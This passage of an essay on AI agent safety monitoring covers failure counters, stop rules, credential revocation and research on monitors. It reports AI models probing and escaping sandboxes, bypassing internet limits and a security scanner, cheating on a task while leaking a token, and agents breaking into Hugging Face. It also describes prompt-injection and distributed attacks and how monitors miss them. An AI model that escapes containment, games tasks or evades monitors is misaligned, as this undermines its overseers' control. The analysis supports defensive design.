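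Something similar could happen with a failure counter if people can see the total. A team that knows its agent is one failure away from losing permissions may rush to run its riskiest job before that happens. The Spanish evidence suggests that this temptation will be weaker if the first response is brief and mild.

### Knight Capital and limits on exposure

The failure at Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, was much closer to the kind of problem a running total is meant to catch. On 1 August 2012 Knight introduced new trading software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server began running old code that no longer recognised when an order was complete, so the server kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, averaging around 100 shares per trade. It lost more than $460 million.

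A 100-share trade is normal, so a check on individual trades would have passed most of them. But together they left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At a steady pace, the total would have exceeded $100 million in about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, a limit that stopped trading at that point would have kept the loss to about $7 million.

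The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, already required such a limit. Its Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that would take their total exposure, meaning how much they could lose, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look wrong by price or size, either one at a time or over a short period. Because the total measures exposure, each order is weighted by its dollar amount.

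Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the positions, but according to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could stop orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen. The order also describes 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

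The staff's first attempt at a repair made things worse because they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run the old code too. An automatic stop would have given them time to find the cause without losing about $10 million a minute. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

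Knight could stop trading at little risk to anyone else, but a chemical plant can't always stop so safely. An emergency shutdown changes temperatures and pressures quickly, strains equipment and may force the plant to burn off large amounts of gas. Operators then have to restart the plant, which involves unusual steps and more manual work. The US Chemical Safety Board has said that serious process accidents occur five times as often during startup as in normal operation. BP's Texas City unit exploded during a restart. Every false trip therefore exposes workers to the danger of an unnecessary restart.

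An agent halfway through moving customer records to a new database can be in a similar position, because stopping it immediately may leave some records in both places and others in neither. Before relying on a stop, the designer has to decide what counts as a safe state. The agent might finish the current record, or the system might undo the whole move.

Engineers reduce false trips by making sensors vote. Suppose that over some period each sensor has a 2% chance of giving a false signal, and a 1% chance of missing a real danger. If the errors are independent, the arrangement makes a large difference:

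| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 4% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.04% | 2% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.12% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a plant can reduce either false stops or missed stops, but only by increasing the other. With three sensors, the plant can stop only when at least two call for it, so one false signal can't stop the plant and one broken sensor can't prevent a stop. This two-out-of-three voting is so common in plants where both errors are expensive for that reason. It also lets engineers repair one sensor while the other two keep working.

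Voting helps much less if the sensors fail together. If a tenth of the false signals have a common cause that affects all three sensors, the chance of a false trip rises from 0.12% to about 0.3%. For an AI agent, three copies of one reviewing model would be poor voters, because a bad instruction like the one in Codex in July 2026 could cause the same error in all three. A reviewing model, a fixed list of forbidden actions and a network traffic monitor would be less likely to fail together.

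Warnings don't risk a dangerous shutdown, but they take up operators' attention. In July 1994, an explosion at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Investigators found that the control room had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have read them at that rate. Industry guidance now treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator as an alarm flood.

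People also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. If a company had 1,000 agents and each produced one warning a day, it would get about 42 warnings an hour. One operator spending two minutes on each would need 84 minutes to handle an hour's warnings. The company could group warnings that seem to have the same cause, or only log events that cross the lowest threshold. More staff could also handle the volume, but they wouldn't have any more reason to believe a warning that is nearly always false.

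### Revoking an agent's credentials

Stopping an agent's process may not remove its access, because its credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, usually remain valid after the process ends. AWS warns that someone could restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. The agent may also have put a key somewhere else, and stopping the process wouldn't make that key safe. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a task.

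AWS recommends three steps in a fixed order. The system first copies the agent's memory, active sessions and unfinished operations so investigators can see what the agent was doing. It then blocks all permissions attached to the agent's identity but keeps the identity as evidence. Finally, it notifies programs that depend on the agent so they can switch to a fallback.

Copying the evidence first makes sense if it takes a second. If it takes a minute and the agent is sending customer data to an outsider, the operator should revoke access first, even though some evidence may be lost. The operator also needs to cancel any keys the agent created or copied, because blocking the agent's own identity may not disable them. AWS advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

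A stop can also come too late. OpenAI offers developers a monitor that looks for agents misinterpreting their instructions when the consequences could be serious. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action beforehand, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo that action. OpenAI's alerts include a field saying that a request is paused, but this only confirms that OpenAI has registered the block. The developer still has to check whether the agent's work has stopped.

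The restart rule depends on where the agent runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for a model with advanced hacking skills, explains that users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue. A task run through OpenAI's API stops. There is no general way to resume that conversation, and OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically. For some kinds of request, the monitor can only send an alert, so a developer who assumes every alert comes with a stop could leave a misbehaving agent running.

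### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has also stopped its own work several times. In July 2026, it paused internal access to a model that could work for long periods, after the model kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. The company restored limited access once it had new tests and monitoring.

The August pause followed a more serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to that incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest training run until 28 August.

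OpenAI presents this as its own decision and doesn't mention a failure total. The evidence about Astra involved a threshold for a model's capabilities, not for how often it had failed. The restart was also a matter of judgment. Staff examined each piece of research separately, allowed some to resume and required changes to the rest.

The September pause began after a model in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported. This too was a human decision, as far as OpenAI's published account shows.

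A counter that weighted failures by harm would probably not have triggered such a large response. OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones. It mattered because OpenAI's argument that the training was safe assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet, and the incident showed that it could. It was also the first such incident since the company had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face break-in. A designer can write a rule for this kind of event without keeping a total, by listing the assumptions the system's safety depends on and stopping the system when one of them fails.

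OpenAI had an automatic stop for the individual training run, but it didn't work. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Business Standard reported that the failed automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all.

In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If that rule applied here, the stop came about two hours late. The rule is still good because it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure. But someone has to carry out the pause, and people may hesitate if they think a machine is already responsible for it.

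OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environment and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but not for the model that had got out.

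This was a much stronger test than ten trial calls because it involved looking for new kinds of failure, instead of waiting to see whether the old one recurred. But OpenAI chose the conditions and decided when it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in the company's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they hadn't verified the fixes.

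## What a total of failures misses

A failure counter can work as designed and stay at zero while an agent does serious harm. This can happen when each action was allowed, the failures went into separate totals, or nobody recorded them.

### When every step is allowed

Suppose a user asks an agent to check some supplier invoices and send the company's outside auditor only the totals. One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Sending the file would break the user's instruction, but there is no failure event to add to the total.

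*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain a monitor that tracks where information goes. When the agent writes a file, the monitor records every source the agent used. If the agent copies from that file into another, the new file inherits the same history. Before the agent sends or shares anything, the monitor compares this history with the user's instructions. It then reports that the action is allowed, that it is a violation, or that the record is too incomplete to tell.

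The test included 120 scripted situations in which the agent's next action would break the user's instructions. In 80 of them, the violation was visible only from earlier steps. The monitor caught 69 of these (86.2%) and raised false alerts in 5 of 120 harmless situations. Without its record of accumulated effects, it caught only 16 (20%) and raised 3 false alerts.

The 80 situations were five variants each of 16 templates. If variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to 14 out of 16, and the true rate could be from about 62% to 98%. By the same reasoning, the rate without the record could be as high as 46%, so the record almost certainly helps, but it is not yet clear how much.

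Most of this monitor's alerts would probably be false in ordinary work, as with refusals in Claude Code. If 1 in every 1,000 checked actions were a violation, only about 2% of the alerts would be real.

The monitor also needs a clear instruction from the user and a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the monitor caught 30 of the 80 violations and raised 15 false alerts. When they hid part of the record, it caught 51. Blocking every unclear case then reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent could finish to 77%.

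The monitor worked well as an automatic block when it had a complete record. It reduced the number of attacked runs in which two small open models did something forbidden from 110 of 240 to 13. The number of harmless runs they completed fell only from 214 to 206.

When Claude Code's counter trips, a person has to decide what to do, and that person may not see the earlier steps either. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log approved 32.5%. Approval fell to 24.2% when the screen instead organised the same facts around one sentence about the combined effect, though this further drop could be due to chance. The extra information roughly doubled the typical decision time, from 16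 seconds to 33.

### Predicting a violation from permitted actions

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict violations several steps ahead. Their monitor records the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its latest action can be undone. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how often an agent in each state went on to commit a violation within a given number of steps.

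In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, warning an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 53% of violations and wrongly flagged 38% of safe runs. Showing that model the three most recent actions raised detection by 5 points, to 58%, and false alarms by 9 points, to 47%.

The monitor's results look less impressive when broken down by task type. Across 357 runs, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without looking at any actions, would have caught 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The monitor, which also had access to the task type, did about as well.

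Dhodapkar and Pishori also defined a violation broadly, as any run in which the agent read sensitive data and then did something irreversible over a network. The monitor couldn't read the contents of emails, so an email counted as a leak even if the agent had removed all personal details from it. Their test is better evidence that agents often combine sensitive data with outside communication than that the monitor can predict real harm.

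### A weighted sum of warning signs

A designer could also keep the familiar running total but add up warning signs instead of failures. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested this on conversations that become harmful gradually. They combined three signals:

- how far the conversation had moved from its starting point
- how much sensitive information the model had revealed about people or organisations
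- whether the model was refusing less often

With hand-chosen weights, the sum scored 0.598. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation gets a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful conversations, the sum flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. A small neural network trained on the same signals and a few others scored 0.993 and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless conversations.

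The sum did badly mostly because of one kind of harm. It scored 0.985 on conversations that split a forbidden request into pieces and 1.000 on those that wore down the model's refusals, but only 0.159 on those that collected facts about a person. Many harmless conversations in the last group were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the names and places in them raised their scores. The first signal alone scored at least 0.99 on two kinds of harm and zero on the third, so no single weight for it could work for all three.

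When Mishra and colleagues had another model reword the conversations, the network's own score fell to 0.829 and the share of harmless conversations it flagged rose to 42.5%. A version trained to ignore the type of harm scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded conversations, but it still flagged 17.5% of the harmless reworded ones. The networks also did poorly on most kinds of harm that were absent from their training data.

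All these conversations came from templates. On 750 attacks from a separate collection written by people, the original network still scored 0.919, but it caught only 21% of them with the threshold from the template conversations. Like Dubey's monitor, it needs recalibrating for new traffic, even if its scores still rank conversations well.

### Monitors that read the whole session

On the same benchmark, a general-purpose language model that read each complete conversation scored 1.000. It took one to three seconds per conversation and required sending the text to an outside company. The perfect score may be due more to the benchmark than to the method. Llama Guard 3, a safety model that also read whole conversations, scored 0.996 on a version of the artificial benchmark but only 0.695 on the attacks written by people.

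OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a session as it develops. OpenAI built it after pausing access to its long-running model. In one incident before the pause, the model found a way around a security scanner that had blocked it. A counter of blocked actions would have recorded one failure and missed the successful workaround.

The monitor checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This final check depends on the user's attention, and a user who wants the job finished has a reason to let the model continue.

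OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, but OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The comparison is also less exact because the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. In one of them, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines. The rating is fair as a measure of harm, because the attempt failed, but the attempt probably deserves more weight as evidence.

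A designer can combine this kind of monitor with a counter by treating each alert as a heavily weighted failure, or by letting a clear violation stop the agent immediately. The total would then still be useful when the monitor raises several weak alarms that wouldn't individually justify a stop.

### Which failures should share a total

Failures can also be split across separate totals that never reach a threshold. In Claude Code, a new session starts a new count, even if the agent still has the instruction that caused the failures.

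A wider scope prevents this, but it makes some problems harder to see. Suppose a company runs ten agents, each of which normally has 2 minor failures a week. It can give every agent its own counter that trips at 8 failures in a week, or use one shared counter that trips at 31. If failures are independent, the chances of a trip in any week are:

| What happens that week | Ten separate counters | One shared counter |
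|---|---|---|
| All ten agents are healthy (false trip) | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| One agent's average rises from 2 failures to 6 | 26% | 10% |
| Every agent's average rises from 2 failures to 3 | 11% | 45% |

As with Şenol's pooled dialogues, a shared total helps when all the agents decline together but can hide a single bad agent. The company could run both kinds of counter and have a false trip in at most 2.4% of weeks.

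When an agent's own counter trips, the company knows which agent to stop. Stopping every agent when the shared counter trips could halt nine healthy ones, so it is usually better to look for the cause first, unless the possible harm is severe.

A wider scope matters most when somebody divides a harmful job among several accounts so that no account looks suspicious. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that is in effect a failure counter for similar requests from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score, groups similar requests, and adds up the highest scores in each group. When the sum is high enough, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

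Brown and colleagues mixed simulated attacks with 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor, which pooled information across conversations, caught 65.8% of the attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55% at the same rate of false refusals. With ten times as many harmless conversations as attacks, the pooling monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, compared with 75% for the separate monitor at a roughly similar rate of false refusals.

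The improvement is useful, but at a rate of 1.47%, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations still include a false refusal. Brown and colleagues also found that the advantage of pooling shrinks as harmless traffic becomes very large, and a major AI company probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

An early version of the monitor kept ambiguous requests in a group's memory for too long, which caused many false alarms. The researchers then removed duplicates and used only the most suspicious requests as evidence. Anyone who pools failures also has to decide when they expire and avoid counting them twice, and each mistake affects more people.

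Pooling also reduces privacy. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps suspicious requests and shows them to a language model alongside requests from other customers. A hospital or law firm might reasonably object, even if no other customer saw the text. The operator could keep only scores and broad categories, and delete them after a few weeks, but the language model would then have much less evidence.

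Another danger is blaming the wrong person. If a student's security exercise looks like part of someone else's attack, the two may be counted together, and the attacker's requests could bring their shared total to the threshold. Keeping a total for each account prevents this only if each account belongs to one person. Colleagues who share an account also share its total, and an attacker can open new accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that a defender can track each user under a stable identifier, but notes that attackers may try to avoid tracking by changing accounts.

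The best scope for a total is usually whatever the failures might have in common. If the suspected cause is a bad instruction, the total should cover every agent with that instruction. If it is a stolen key, the total should cover every action that used the key. An operator can label each failure with the agent, model version, instructions and key involved, and keep a total for each. Every extra total adds some false trips, so the thresholds have to be higher than they would be with only one total.

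### Why people stop reporting

Some failures are counted only if someone reports them. If reporting a failure can lead to a penalty, people have a reason to keep quiet, and the total can fall even though nothing has become safer.

Under-reporting of workplace injuries shows how far a recorded total can fall below the true one. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) compared the US government's survey of employers with other records from Michigan, such as compensation claims. The survey missed 61% of cases, or up to 68% with an estimate of the cases missing from every source included. Poor paperwork probably explains some of the missing cases, so these figures don't measure deliberate concealment.

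Under-reporting can also be worst where safety is worst. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, studied 38 construction companies. Companies with a poor safety climate, where employees thought safety had a low priority, left 81% of eligible injuries out of their official records, compared with 47% at companies with a good climate. At those rates, a company with 100 injuries would report 19, while a safer one of the same size with 50 injuries would report about 27. A regulator that relied on the totals would inspect the safer company. The study doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, but penalties for high totals would give the worse company more reason to hide its injuries.

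American aviation developed a partial solution after an accident in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

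Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report a mistake or near miss to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes.

The system also offers limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot also can't have had another violation confirmed by the FAA in the previous five years, so someone who keeps breaking the rules can't rely on the immunity.

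A counter that penalises individuals can't use confidential reports, because nobody can tell whose total should rise. The reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens, since people choose whether to report, and NASA warns against using them that way. They are useful for revealing dangers that a regulator or airline may not have known to look for.

A company that runs AI agents could use a similar arrangement. Staff would report agents' near misses to a safety team that has no influence over their pay or their project's budget, and the reports wouldn't add points to any total. The team could then use the reports to decide which failures the company should detect automatically.

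### What automatic logs leave out

Failure counts for AI agents have an advantage over injury records, because many of them don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Codex and Claude Code count refused actions automatically, so a developer who is worried about a project can't leave one out.

An automatic detector counts only the failures it recognises, so a total of zero can mean either that the agent behaved well or that the detector missed every failure. A team can also lower the total by narrowing the definition of a failure, which takes only one decision and may look like a technical correction.

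*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 language models recognise danger in 1,139 simulated agent runs that each moved gradually towards a hazard. On average, the models stopped 47% of the runs too early. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped 41% at the right time and for the right reason.

Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, were reacting to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues removed those words, the open models lost much of their ability to detect the hazards. A failure counter using such a detector could add points when an agent edits a safety manual but none when it deletes customer files with an ordinary command.

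GPT-4o's lead is hard to interpret because the same model produced the first set of labels, although a second model and human reviewers checked them. Newer models may do better than those tested. Every run was designed to lead to a hazard, so the test can't measure how often the models would interrupt ordinary work.

Changing the detector can also change the total, even if the agents behave as before. If the old detector recognised half of all failures and an update raises this to 80%, the average total will rise by 60%. A threshold based on the old detector will then cause more false trips until the designer adjusts it.

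Two independent detectors can provide a rough estimate of what both have missed. Rosenman and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate the injuries missing from every source. If one detector finds 40 failures and another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the detectors found 50 different failures, so about 10 are probably missing from both lists. If both detectors react to the same alarming words, they will find many of the same failures and the estimate will be too low. The operator should also have people read a random sample of the sessions in which neither detector found anything.
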